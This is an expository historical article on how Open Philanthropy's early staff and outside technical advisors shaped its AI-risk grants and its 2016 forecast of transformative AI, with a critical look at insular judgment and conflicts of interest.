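# Early AI program staff and technical advisors at Open Philanthropy

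## The early staff, the outside advisors and their roles

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began funding work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen later recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few other philanthropists were active in the field at the time. Over the next four years, six staff members and four outside researchers did much of the work of deciding where this money went. Most of the ten came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Several were friends, and a few lived in the same house.

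### The organisations in 2015

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. GiveWell recommends charities with well-tested programmes, such as malaria prevention. In 2011 GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, launched a joint project to look for good uses of money that did not meet GiveWell's demand for proof. They called it GiveWell Labs until August 2014. Open Philanthropy says it became independent only in 2017.

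Two small institutes had already spent years on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and now closed, studied strategic questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, did mathematical research. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put each institute's annual budget at about $1 million, though Open Philanthropy later reported that MIRI actually spent $1.65 million in 2015. By either figure, a single grant of half a million dollars could change what such an institute was able to do.

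MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend (writers in 2016 often called it "value alignment"). Its research agenda, Agent Foundations, set out a list of problems and why solving them would reduce the risk. Its researchers used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner should reason and decide. The main part of the agenda was highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the search for complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making.

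Open Philanthropy used a term of its own for the technology it was worried about. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
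- It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for instance in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Such a system need not be conscious or match people at everything. The term therefore covers more than "artificial general intelligence" or Bostrom's "superintelligence".

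### The people

According to Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, only six people spent more than half their time on Open Philanthropy at the start of 2015. Three of them were involved in its AI grants: Karnofsky, Howie Lempel, and Nick Beckstead, a former member of FHI who had just joined.

Luke Muehlhauser is the only recruit whose starting day is on record. After more than three years as MIRI's executive director, he told its supporters in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he would start a research job at GiveWell on June 1, 2015. He said he planned to keep supporting MIRI financially and as a close advisor.

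Daniel Dewey had worked at FHI and at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that ran a grant competition for AI safety research in 2015. He had also been a research associate at MIRI, as Open Philanthropy noted when it made its case for the cause in May 2016. He started as a contractor mapping the field, was doing that work by September 2015, and was a full-time employee by April 2016. By then, Helen Toner was leading the work of processing and writing up grants with her colleague Nicole Ross. Karnofsky gave no exact starting dates for Lempel, Dewey or Toner, so the table lists when each first appears in Open Philanthropy's reports.

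The technical advisors were outside researchers whom Open Philanthropy consulted on AI, chiefly Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. MIRI (2016) listed their affiliations that September. Amodei was at OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, and Olah was at Google Brain, an AI research group inside Google. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Steinhardt was at Stanford. Christiano had also joined OpenAI by March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to the laboratory.

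| Person | Came from | Joined, or first on record | Role | Main part in AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | GiveWell (co-founder) | 2011, with GiveWell Labs | Executive director | Signed off on grants with Cari Tuna; made the 2016 forecast; took a seat on OpenAI's board |
| Howie Lempel | Not stated | Start of 2015 | Program officer, global catastrophic risks; had left the post by April 2017 | Handled the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute |
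| Nick Beckstead | FHI | Start of 2015 | Program officer, scientific research | Led the investigation of MIRI in 2016 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | MIRI (executive director) | June 1, 2015 | Research analyst | Reviewed past forecasts of AI; later led grants on AI policy |
| Daniel Dewey | FHI, Future of Life Institute | Contractor by September 2015, employee by April 2016 | Program officer, risks from advanced AI | Studied MIRI's research agenda; led technical grants to academics |
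| Helen Toner | Not stated | By April 2016 | Senior research analyst | Managed the grant process; advised on AI policy |
| Dario Amodei | Stanford (postdoctoral fellow) | January 2014 | Advisor | Future of Life Institute review panel; 2016 forecast; review of MIRI |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley (doctoral student) | Consulted in May 2015, advisor by September 2016 | Advisor | Review of MIRI |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford (doctoral student) | August 2015 | Advisor | 2016 forecast; review of MIRI |
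| Chris Olah | Google Brain | May 2016 | Advisor | 2016 forecast; review of MIRI |

### How Open Philanthropy decided on a grant

Each grant had an investigator, usually a program officer. Karnofsky used that title for the staff mainly responsible for making recommendations to decision-makers. According to Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, the investigator first found out, without taking up much of the applicant's time, why the grant was worth making, how much money the applicant wanted, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. The investigator then asked senior colleagues for permission to express "strong interest". Both sides put serious work into the details only after that, and the investigator returned to senior staff with any remaining doubts before asking for final approval. Sometimes another staff member had the job of challenging the case, but the grant could go ahead without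 that person's agreement.

In April 2016, Tuna and Karnofsky had to sign off on every recommendation, as Open Philanthropy explained in an essay on what it called hits-based giving. From mid-2015 most of the money sat in a donor-advised fund, an account at another organisation, and that organisation could in principle refuse a recommendation. Tuna and Karnofsky wanted to check less as they came to trust each program officer more, and by March 2017 they had turned this into the "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 percent, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 percent was at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks against harm to Open Philanthropy itself.

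The argument for giving individuals so much weight starts from expected value, the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths with one of the same size that has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. He counted the two as equally good, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. If a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves, a funder should accept many failures to get one of them. Karnofsky thought that large groups rarely choose projects that are likely to fail but could succeed enormously. He argued that a compromise among many people with different views would probably be reasonable and easy to defend but was unlikely to be extraordinary, because the case for an extraordinary grant tends to rest on knowledge that one person has built up over years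 and cannot fully pass on. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published, he compared the organization with hedge funds and venture capital firms, where a change in how the leaders see the world can change the whole strategy.

Karnofsky saw a weakness in his argument, which is that outsiders can't easily distinguish an idea that only a well-informed insider can appreciate from one that only a group of friends believes in. He accepted that his organisation would often appear overconfident and underinformed, and that it ran a real risk of being so.

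Investigators argued for grants in internal memos. Once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other staff turned the memo into a text for publication. Karnofsky wanted it this way so that nobody would avoid a good grant because it was hard to explain. This matters for reconstructing the decisions, because they were based on the memos rather than the published reasons, though the latter are often frank and detailed.

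### How it found its advisors

The best documented of the four came in as a biologist. Around 2013 Karnofsky was studying how a funder might speed up progress in the life sciences, at a time when everyone GiveWell employed was a generalist. To judge the complaints it was hearing about the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, GiveWell (2014) thought it would need staff or advisors with substantial technical knowledge. The most helpful person so far, GiveWell reported in the same post, had been Amodei, who was studying proteins at Stanford's medical school. He had won a prize for his doctoral thesis in neuroscience. He was also a long-standing GiveWell supporter and Karnofsky's housemate. By the end of that January he had the title of scientific advisor, which appears next to his name in GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Bruce Alberts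 on January 29, 2014* (2014). He kept the role when he moved into machine learning at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. (He later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where Fortune (2025) found Karnofsky at work too.)

Steinhardt's involvement goes back nearly as far. He and Amodei went with Karnofsky to a meeting with MIRI in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Christiano first appears as an expert the staff interviewed, in Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), and is called an advisor only later.

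Karnofsky openly explained the choice in May 2016, when he called Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He said that they were relatively junior and did not represent the field, but that he knew them well enough to follow their discussions at length. For the life sciences, Open Philanthropy advertised for a full-time scientific advisor and gave candidates trial assignments, but it mentioned no such search in its accounts of the AI advisors. It listed the four in its write-up of the MIRI grant without mentioning a fee or a contract, so it is unclear whether it paid them. Payment would have given them a reason to please Open Philanthropy, in addition to any other interests they had. All four were building careers in the field that the grants were supposed to shape.

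Their advice could affect which projects received funding. In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's competition, which was funded mostly by Elon Musk. Lempel dealt with the institute, Dewey helped it run the competition, and Amodei sat on the panel that judged the proposals. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the staff recalled that Amodei had argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. The staff believed, but were not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. All this happened before Open Philanthropy had decided to make its own grant.

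Open Philanthropy relied on researchers deliberately. It said in 2016 that it would have stayed out of the competition if its nontechnical staff had needed to pick the winners. It considered AI researchers the best judges of which technical problems were promising and which of their colleagues had done impressive work.

### Three questions to ask of a decision

Karnofsky wrote about the danger of a "bubble" or "echo chamber", a set of people who reinforce each other's views and hear too few counterarguments. Here, "insular judgment" means judgment that is formed among people who share assumptions or interests and that outside opinion can hardly change. Friends who agree with one another are not insular if a stranger's good objection can still stop them. An insular circle may also turn out to be right.

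Open Philanthropy expected its staff to tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best opposing arguments, understand the main issues themselves, ask how their relationships might distort their view, and listen to colleagues without such ties. These safeguards are sensible, but they all depend on insiders, and none gives an outsider the power to block a grant. Whether they worked has to be judged case by case.

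The number of people Open Philanthropy consulted matters less than whether any of them had different training or a known objection, and what those people got to see. Another reader who shares the others' starting assumptions may improve the details but miss the main error. The record of these consultations will sometimes be incomplete, because Open Philanthropy held many of its talks with AI researchers in confidence.

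Outside advisors could not have changed a decision if they spoke after it was made, or if they answered a narrower question than the one at issue. Karnofsky's stated policy was to be informed about expert opinion without deferring to it, though he would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed. Read literally, this policy allows a grant that one expert supports and all the others oppose. A long list of reviewers is therefore weak evidence that outside opinion mattered, and it is more telling if a grant shrank or a plan changed after the reviews.

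An advisor might have a stake in a grant through a job with the grantee, a research agenda of their own that the grant would favour, or a personal tie to an applicant or decision-maker. Their advice could still be sound, but a reader needs to know about the stake to discount for it. The field was so small that the people who knew most about a proposal were often involved in it, and Karnofsky refused to exclude friends for that reason. For some early grants, Open Philanthropy published relationship disclosures, which described the ties between its own people and the grantee. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded, so such ties are harder to identify from outside for later grants.

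## Why Open Philanthropy relied on people it already knew

At first, Karnofsky trusted established experts far more than the people he later consulted about AI. He met MIRI's supporters in 2007 and enjoyed their ideas but felt unqualified to judge them, and he was struck most by how few people with relevant credentials agreed. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and that some of the people worried about it had values much like his own, but he still declined to recommend MIRI to donors.

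### The argument from silence

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, laid out his full case against funding MIRI. MIRI hoped to work out in theory a goal that would be safe to give to a machine far more intelligent than people, before anyone built such a machine. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such a machine above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the theory, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

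He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer design. An "agent" works out which action best serves its goal and then carries it out. A "tool" does the same calculation but only shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes and displays the best one. If advanced AI could work as a tool, people could use it to help design a safe agent, and MIRI's earlier theory might be redundant.

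Karnofsky later explained, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), why the lack of endorsements had weighed so heavily with him. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community has deep expertise in it, with credentials that outsiders can recognise.
2. No such community endorsed MIRI's claims.
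3. The easiest explanation was that the experts had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them.
4. The best candidate for the unstated counterargument was the difference between tools and agents.

The argument depends on the third step. Experts may be silent because they have an answer, but also because they have never thought about the question. Karnofsky asked MIRI's supporters why AI would have to work as an agent and got no good explanation. He also tried the tool idea on friends in technical fields, who often found it intuitive. Their responses made it a plausible objection but didn't show that AI researchers held it.

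He had complained that MIRI looked for people who shared its preconceptions when deciding whom to hire and whose feedback to take seriously. By 2016 he was recommending advisors who shared his own values. People who share values often share preconceptions too, although the two are different.

Several people who later worked on the AI grants read Karnofsky's criticism of MIRI before he published it. He thanked Amodei, Beckstead and Tuna for comments on the draft. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, also read it and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky was already in touch with some of these people while he was a sceptic, so it is hard to attribute his later change of mind to their company alone.

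### What changed his mind

After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had little interest in MIRI's questions, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss the danger. He had lacked this information in 2012. But it was second-hand, and a researcher who finds a subject silly may not explain why to a colleague who takes it seriously.

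GiveWell began a formal investigation in January 2014. Open Philanthropy later reported that GiveWell's staff interviewed the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich over the next few months. By June, Karnofsky guessed that the field was neglecting work that might well be useful.

The biggest shift came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it won a lot of praise, some of it from public figures, and Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher object to it by arguing that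 advanced AI could be a tool.

This is better evidence than the conversations, because it contradicted a prediction implied by Karnofsky's old view. If researchers had a strong counterargument, they would probably have published it in response to a famous book. Several did publish objections, but he found them weak. Open Philanthropy pointed readers to an online debate at Edge.org as a fair sample and agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the best arguments. These critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile feelings, when the worry was about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. That may well be right, but Karnofsky was now relying on his own assessment of a technical debate, which he had once felt unqualified to make.

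In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Lempel and Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy, which called the event "a major update". In an open letter that followed, many prominent researchers called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Karnofsky concluded from everything he had heard that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong, though he did not take the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

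Open Philanthropy reasoned in its 2015 report on the cause that if the letter's signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without meaning this, people in a strong position to examine the issue were perhaps failing to do so, which was also a reason for concern. Each inference is defensible, since a risk that nobody has examined deserves a look, but together they mean that no interpretation of the signatures could have reassured the staff. The absence of a good counterargument at the conference is more informative, though people who dismissed the subject had less reason to travel to Puerto Rico to discuss it.

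Karnofsky also had a technical reason. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and with either method it might be extremely hard to see how the system reached its results. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. This part of his case doesn't depend on why the experts were silent, and any machine-learning researcher could have checked it.

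### Whom to ask when there are no experts

By early 2015 Karnofsky had dropped the first step of his old argument. He now thought that no field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, because the subject mixed technical and social questions and didn't fit naturally into any branch of computer science. Nobody he knew of had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

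Karnofsky's general rule was that a funder new to a topic should look for someone who has thought about it longer and harder, at least as intelligently, and with similar values. He thought effective altruism was the most likely place to find such a person for unusual topics. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he called the movement the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group" (Karnofsky, 2016). He still valued critics who rejected the aim of doing as much good as possible, but thought that people who accepted it were useful in a way that others were not.

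The lack of a single expert field only partly supports this rule. People who have, for example, regulated a dangerous technology or certified aircraft software may understand part of a problem without having studied all of it. The lack of a single field could equally be a reason for a funder to consult many kinds of specialists.

Time spent studying a possible danger is also an awkward guide to whose judgment to trust, because people who find the argument for the danger unconvincing mostly move on. Those still working on it ten years later tend to be the people the argument convinced, whether or not it is sound. Karnofsky's answer was that accomplished people were often too busy to consider such questions carefully, or had trained their habits of thought on other work, and that successful machine-learning researchers had not necessarily reflected on long-term risks. This is plausible, but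 it can be used to discount almost any critic with a demanding career.

Shared values are useful when a funder is deciding whether to spend money on people who will live centuries from now, because the answer depends partly on how much one thinks those people matter. An advisor who disagrees about that will give advice that suits a different funder. Shared values bring no obvious advantage on questions of fact, such as when transformative AI will arrive and which research will make it safer. Advisors who share values may also have the same blogs, arguments and acquaintances in common, and so be wrong in the same direction.

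Suppose a funder averages the estimates of *n* advisors who have no systematic bias. Each has an error variance *v* (the average squared miss), and the errors of any two have a correlation *r*. The error variance of the average is then *v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). For four friends with *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, it is 0.625, and adding more friends of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.5. Four strangers with independent errors do better than the four friends if each has a variance of 2, which gives 0.5, but worse if each has a variance of 3, which gives 0.75. These numbers are invented, and nobody measured the real ones. Friends who know much more can be the better choice, but consulting a fifth or sixth friend adds little.

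Karnofsky did offer some evidence that the movement's judgment was good. Between 2013 and 2015 his staff compared possible causes by importance, neglect and tractability, and most of those that excited effective altruists came out very well. He concluded that the movement's enthusiasm predicted what he would find promising after more investigation better than he had thought. But the comparison he described measured whether he and the movement agreed, not whether either was right, and a number of the employees he worked with belonged to the movement.

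Earlier, in his first years at GiveWell, he suspected that it was a weakness to like this community's style of argument, and he tried to become more like people with solid achievements. He stopped trying because the more he learned about the topics, the more he agreed with the effective altruists. That could have happened because they were right, or because he was spending more time with them.

Karnofsky expected readers to ask about his social circle, and wrote that it had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had much stronger connections in effective altruism, and had encountered some of its members' views that way. His other housemates tended to sympathise with the movement's goals without being closely involved. He had little social contact with other members, though he met a fair number through work. Outsiders cannot check how much this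 mattered, and Karnofsky himself could hardly measure it. His answer also covers only effective altruists. Friendship had affected what he heard about machine learning experts too, because friends in the field had supplied much of the evidence that their colleagues had no hidden counterargument.

In early 2016, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers whom its staff did not know well for conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most seemed generally supportive, but most had not spent much time on the question, and a few well-known researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. The staff came away slightly more positive about the cause. It was reasonable to report this in a post that also acknowledged the risk of an "echo chamber",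 but mild approval from researchers who had not thought much about the question is weak support for any answer to it.

Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) describes a conversation about why Hanson doubted a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. He drew on an economist's knowledge of how complex systems usually improve and how much advantage an innovation tends to bring.

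### The Future of Life Institute's grant round

Open Philanthropy first provided funding based on its new view in 2015. After the Puerto Rico conference, Musk pledged $10 million for research, and the Future of Life Institute planned to give out about $6 million of it in a first round. The institute promised applicants confidential review by recognised experts, similar to the process at large American science agencies (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Almost 300 teams applied.

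Lempel went through the first-round applications with Amodei's help. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), they and their colleagues concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and around May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. The expert panel met in late June to choose the winners, and Open Philanthropy's representatives there concentrated on the proposals its money would affect. Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest. This was roughly a sixth of the approximately $7 million that Tegmark, the institute's leader, announced for 37 teams in *And the winners are…* (2015).

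The institute polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy's own reading suggested that significantly fewer were very strong. Having a trusted technical reader helped, because staff without a background in AI would have struggled to notice the gap. Open Philanthropy's staff attributed such problems to the fact that the institute was asking them for money while also helping them judge where money was needed.

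Open Philanthropy disclosed at length how its staff were connected to people involved in the round. Five applicants, like Beckstead, had worked for FHI or been associated with it. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its director, Nate Soares, shared a house with Toner. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee, submitted two more. Another applicant, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific advisor to the organization.

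The winners were nonetheless varied. Grants went to a MIRI researcher, to Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon for work on AI systems that explain their decisions, and to Heather Roff for a study of human control over autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety field.

Deep learning was also somewhat under-represented in the round, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Based on reviewers' advice, the institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums had made applying seem hardly worth the effort. It decided to have people from the relevant academic field comment on future application processes before anything went out.

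The panel gave outsiders real power over which projects got money, but nobody asked it whether AI risk was a good cause for a philanthropist. Open Philanthropy had settled that question largely through the reasoning and contacts described above.

### Christiano's interview and Dewey's survey

While the applications were under review, Beckstead interviewed Christiano, one of the eventual winners. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), Christiano thought that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for it. He also thought that other considerations offset this, such as the chance of using AI against other threats to humanity's survival, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

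He was more confident about funders. He thought a funder that cared about safety would probably reduce the risk by starting to pay for AI research, even research that might bring very advanced AI closer, because it might push the field towards safety. He also favoured general improvements to the field, such as bringing in more talented researchers, which he expected to help all kinds of projects, including those on safety.

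This was encouraging advice for a funder about to enter the field, and it came from someone who stood to gain if it did. That does not make the advice wrong, and Christiano was open about his uncertainty. But the second point is contestable, since a funder can speed up a technology without gaining any influence over how others use it. Beckstead also had ties to the person he spoke to in his next recorded interview on these risks. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) shows that he spoke to Bostrom two days later. Bostrom was still director of the institute where Beckstead had worked.

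Dewey, who had helped run the competition, was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts for the grant. He was also a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the decision. Later that year Open Philanthropy contracted Dewey to survey the whole field. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the cause still needed a new funder, because the events that had persuaded him might also have persuaded other donors.

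That October, Dewey also published *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* (Dewey, 2015), which divided the research into technical foresight (what superintelligent systems might be like), strategy (how society should respond) and system design (how to build reliable systems with the right values). He wrote it for the Global Priorities Project, and it may have been separate from the survey.

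In May 2016, Open Philanthropy summarised its view of the field and promised a fuller document later. AI research was large and growing, but only a few organisations concentrated on the risks, and most of them had ties to effective altruism. Musk, the largest private funder, had turned his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky concluded that the cause was still highly neglected. That conclusion, the grant round and a new forecast that transformative AI might arrive within twenty years persuaded him to make the cause a major priority.

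Dewey was well suited to the survey because he had worked at or with three of the organisations in question and knew what they did. But coming from the small safety field also made him more likely to overlook relevant work outside it, such as that of engineers who make software more reliable but may never describe this as reducing the risks of advanced AI. Leaving them out would make the area seem emptier than it was. Karnofsky observed that few people at the risk-focused organisations had substantial experience of mainstream AI research.

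## The 2016 forecast made with three machine-learning researchers

On May 6, 2016, Karnofsky published the forecast that helped make AI a major priority, putting the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also find a probability of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would find at least 1 percent. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a less urgent one.

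Karnofsky could not share most of the conversations behind the forecast, so he described the general process. He began with surveys and trends because he thought readers would expect them to matter most, though he gave much more weight to discussions with his advisors.

### Muehlhauser's reviews of surveys and past forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. He did no literature search because he had followed the small field since 2011. He relied heavily on AI Impacts, a forecasting project where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano had published much of the recent work. Christiano was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors by September 2016, so this evidence also came partly from people close to the organization.

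Muehlhauser was looking for forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky considered this mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI. In most of the surveys, the participants were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had been chosen haphazardly. Muehlhauser found one exception, a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked the hundred most cited living AI scientists to estimate the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of existing.

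| Probability of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50 percent | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90 percent | 2070 | 2168 |

Both answers for 10 percent fall within twenty years of 2016. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that only 29 of the hundred replied.

Karnofsky's main objection to the surveys was that people seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He also suspected that enthusiasts were more likely to take part, which would make the dates too early. But respondents might also be projecting past progress forward without allowing for the money and researchers now entering the field, which would make the dates too late. Muehlhauser added that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems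 impossible without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. In Grace's collection of forecasts, the median date had moved about a year later with every year that passed.

Trends in computer hardware were even less help. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when a computer of that power will be affordable. By one calculation, such a computer already cost about $3 an hour, while another calculation estimated that it would become affordable between 2042 and 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought that software would delay AI anyway.

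When asked what we know about the timing, he answered "Very little." His 70 percent interval for HLMI ran from about 10 to 120 years, though he called it unstable. If he meant to leave equal probability on either side of the interval, he gave HLMI about a 15 percent chance of arriving within ten years, which is higher than the minimum probability Karnofsky gave for twenty years.

Some people told Karnofsky to discount researchers' forecasts heavily because the field had raised false hopes before. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser found that the worst hype about human-level AI ran from 1956 to 1973. Most researchers were cautious afterwards, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. Karnofsky concluded that this history gave little extra reason for doubt, although he saw a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would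 have believed the early forecasts at the time.

Muehlhauser also read early critics of AI, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser had not expected much from someone who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers had hardly replied and had often misrepresented him when they did. He suspected he might not have bothered to read the report at the time. This is an awkward precedent for a forecast that relies on conversations among AI researchers, because the best critic of the field's earlier overconfidence was an outsider whom its members ignored.

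### The discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt

Karnofsky's case, which drew on his talks with these three friends, all early in their careers, depended first on whether AI would need many specialised inventions or only a few general ones. A machine that does scientific research has to read papers, choose questions and design experiments. Progress will come piece by piece if each of these tasks needs a fundamentally different algorithm, but if variations on one algorithm can do them all, a single breakthrough could improve AI at many tasks at once. Karnofsky thought that what was known about brains and AI was compatible with either possibility. Much of AI's history fit the first, but recent progress had made the second more plausible.

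The recent progress came mostly from deep learning, and Dewey listed examples. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. On one speech recognition test, the error rate fell from about 24 percent to about 8 percent between 2011 and 2015. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, in four games out of five. Another system learned to play many Atari games about as well as people, without adjustments for each game.

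One general approach contributed to all of these, which matters because a collection of unrelated inventions would have supported the opposite conclusion. But Dewey chose the examples based on the advisors' impressions of what academic researchers had found impressive or surprising, so the advisors helped select the evidence as well as interpret it. They were better placed to do this than Karnofsky, and the list left out progress in self-driving cars, which might have impressed a layman more. Still, a researcher who expected deep learning to stall would probably have chosen different examples.

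Karnofsky came to think there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

### The document on core open problems

Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt spent several months on a document about "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. They also discussed research that might solve them. Open Philanthropy then invited them to a meeting at its offices with three more early-career researchers from universities and companies, whom Karnofsky did not name. All six went on revising the document together. He hoped they would publish it but left the decision to them. (It is separate from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda on safety research that appeared that June.)

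Karnofsky drew his estimate from this work in roughly the following way:

1. The number of core problems did not look especially large, although the group could have missed many.
2. Several problems might share a solution, and better versions of deep learning might solve many of them.
3. No problem clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain. One candidate for a serious delay was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled.
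4. The people working on the document held views that, taken together, pointed to a probability of 10 percent or more.

He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several hard steps that would take time regardless of effort. He gave such meat at most a 5 percent chance of competing with ordinary meat within twenty years.

The difficult step is from the third point to the fourth, because no formula turns a list of unsolved problems into a date, and the list can't include problems nobody has thought of. The first AI researchers also had a short list. According to one history that Muehlhauser quoted, most of them expected to find out within a few years how people think.

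Karnofsky didn't explain how he combined the six views, and the individual answers are not public. If, for example, five of the researchers had said 2 percent and the sixth had said 50 percent, their average would be 10 percent, the same as if all six had said 10 percent, but their median would be 2 percent. He also didn't say whether they wrote down their estimates before hearing one another's. By the formula in the previous section, if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, for instance, the average of all six would be slightly less accurate than the average of two independent researchers of the same ability.

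He also held the surveys to a standard that he did not apply to this group. He worried that people who answer surveys about advanced AI are unusually enthusiastic about it. That concern applies at least as strongly to six people willing to spend months on speculative work that, as he noted, was unlikely to advance their careers. The group did, however, give its answers careful thought.

Karnofsky gave the advisors' views more weight than the surveys and trends. He said he could have assigned a much lower probability if the advisors had found a longer and more varied list of problems, or had given lower odds themselves. He admitted that outsiders could hardly check this part of his case unless they became experts or formed trusting relationships with advisors of their own.

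### What the 25 conversations could show

Open Philanthropy approached 35 researchers in early 2016, and the 25 who agreed to talk were mostly senior. Talking to them was a useful check against simple mistakes, because one of them would probably have mentioned any well-known obstacle to deep learning that six younger people had overlooked.

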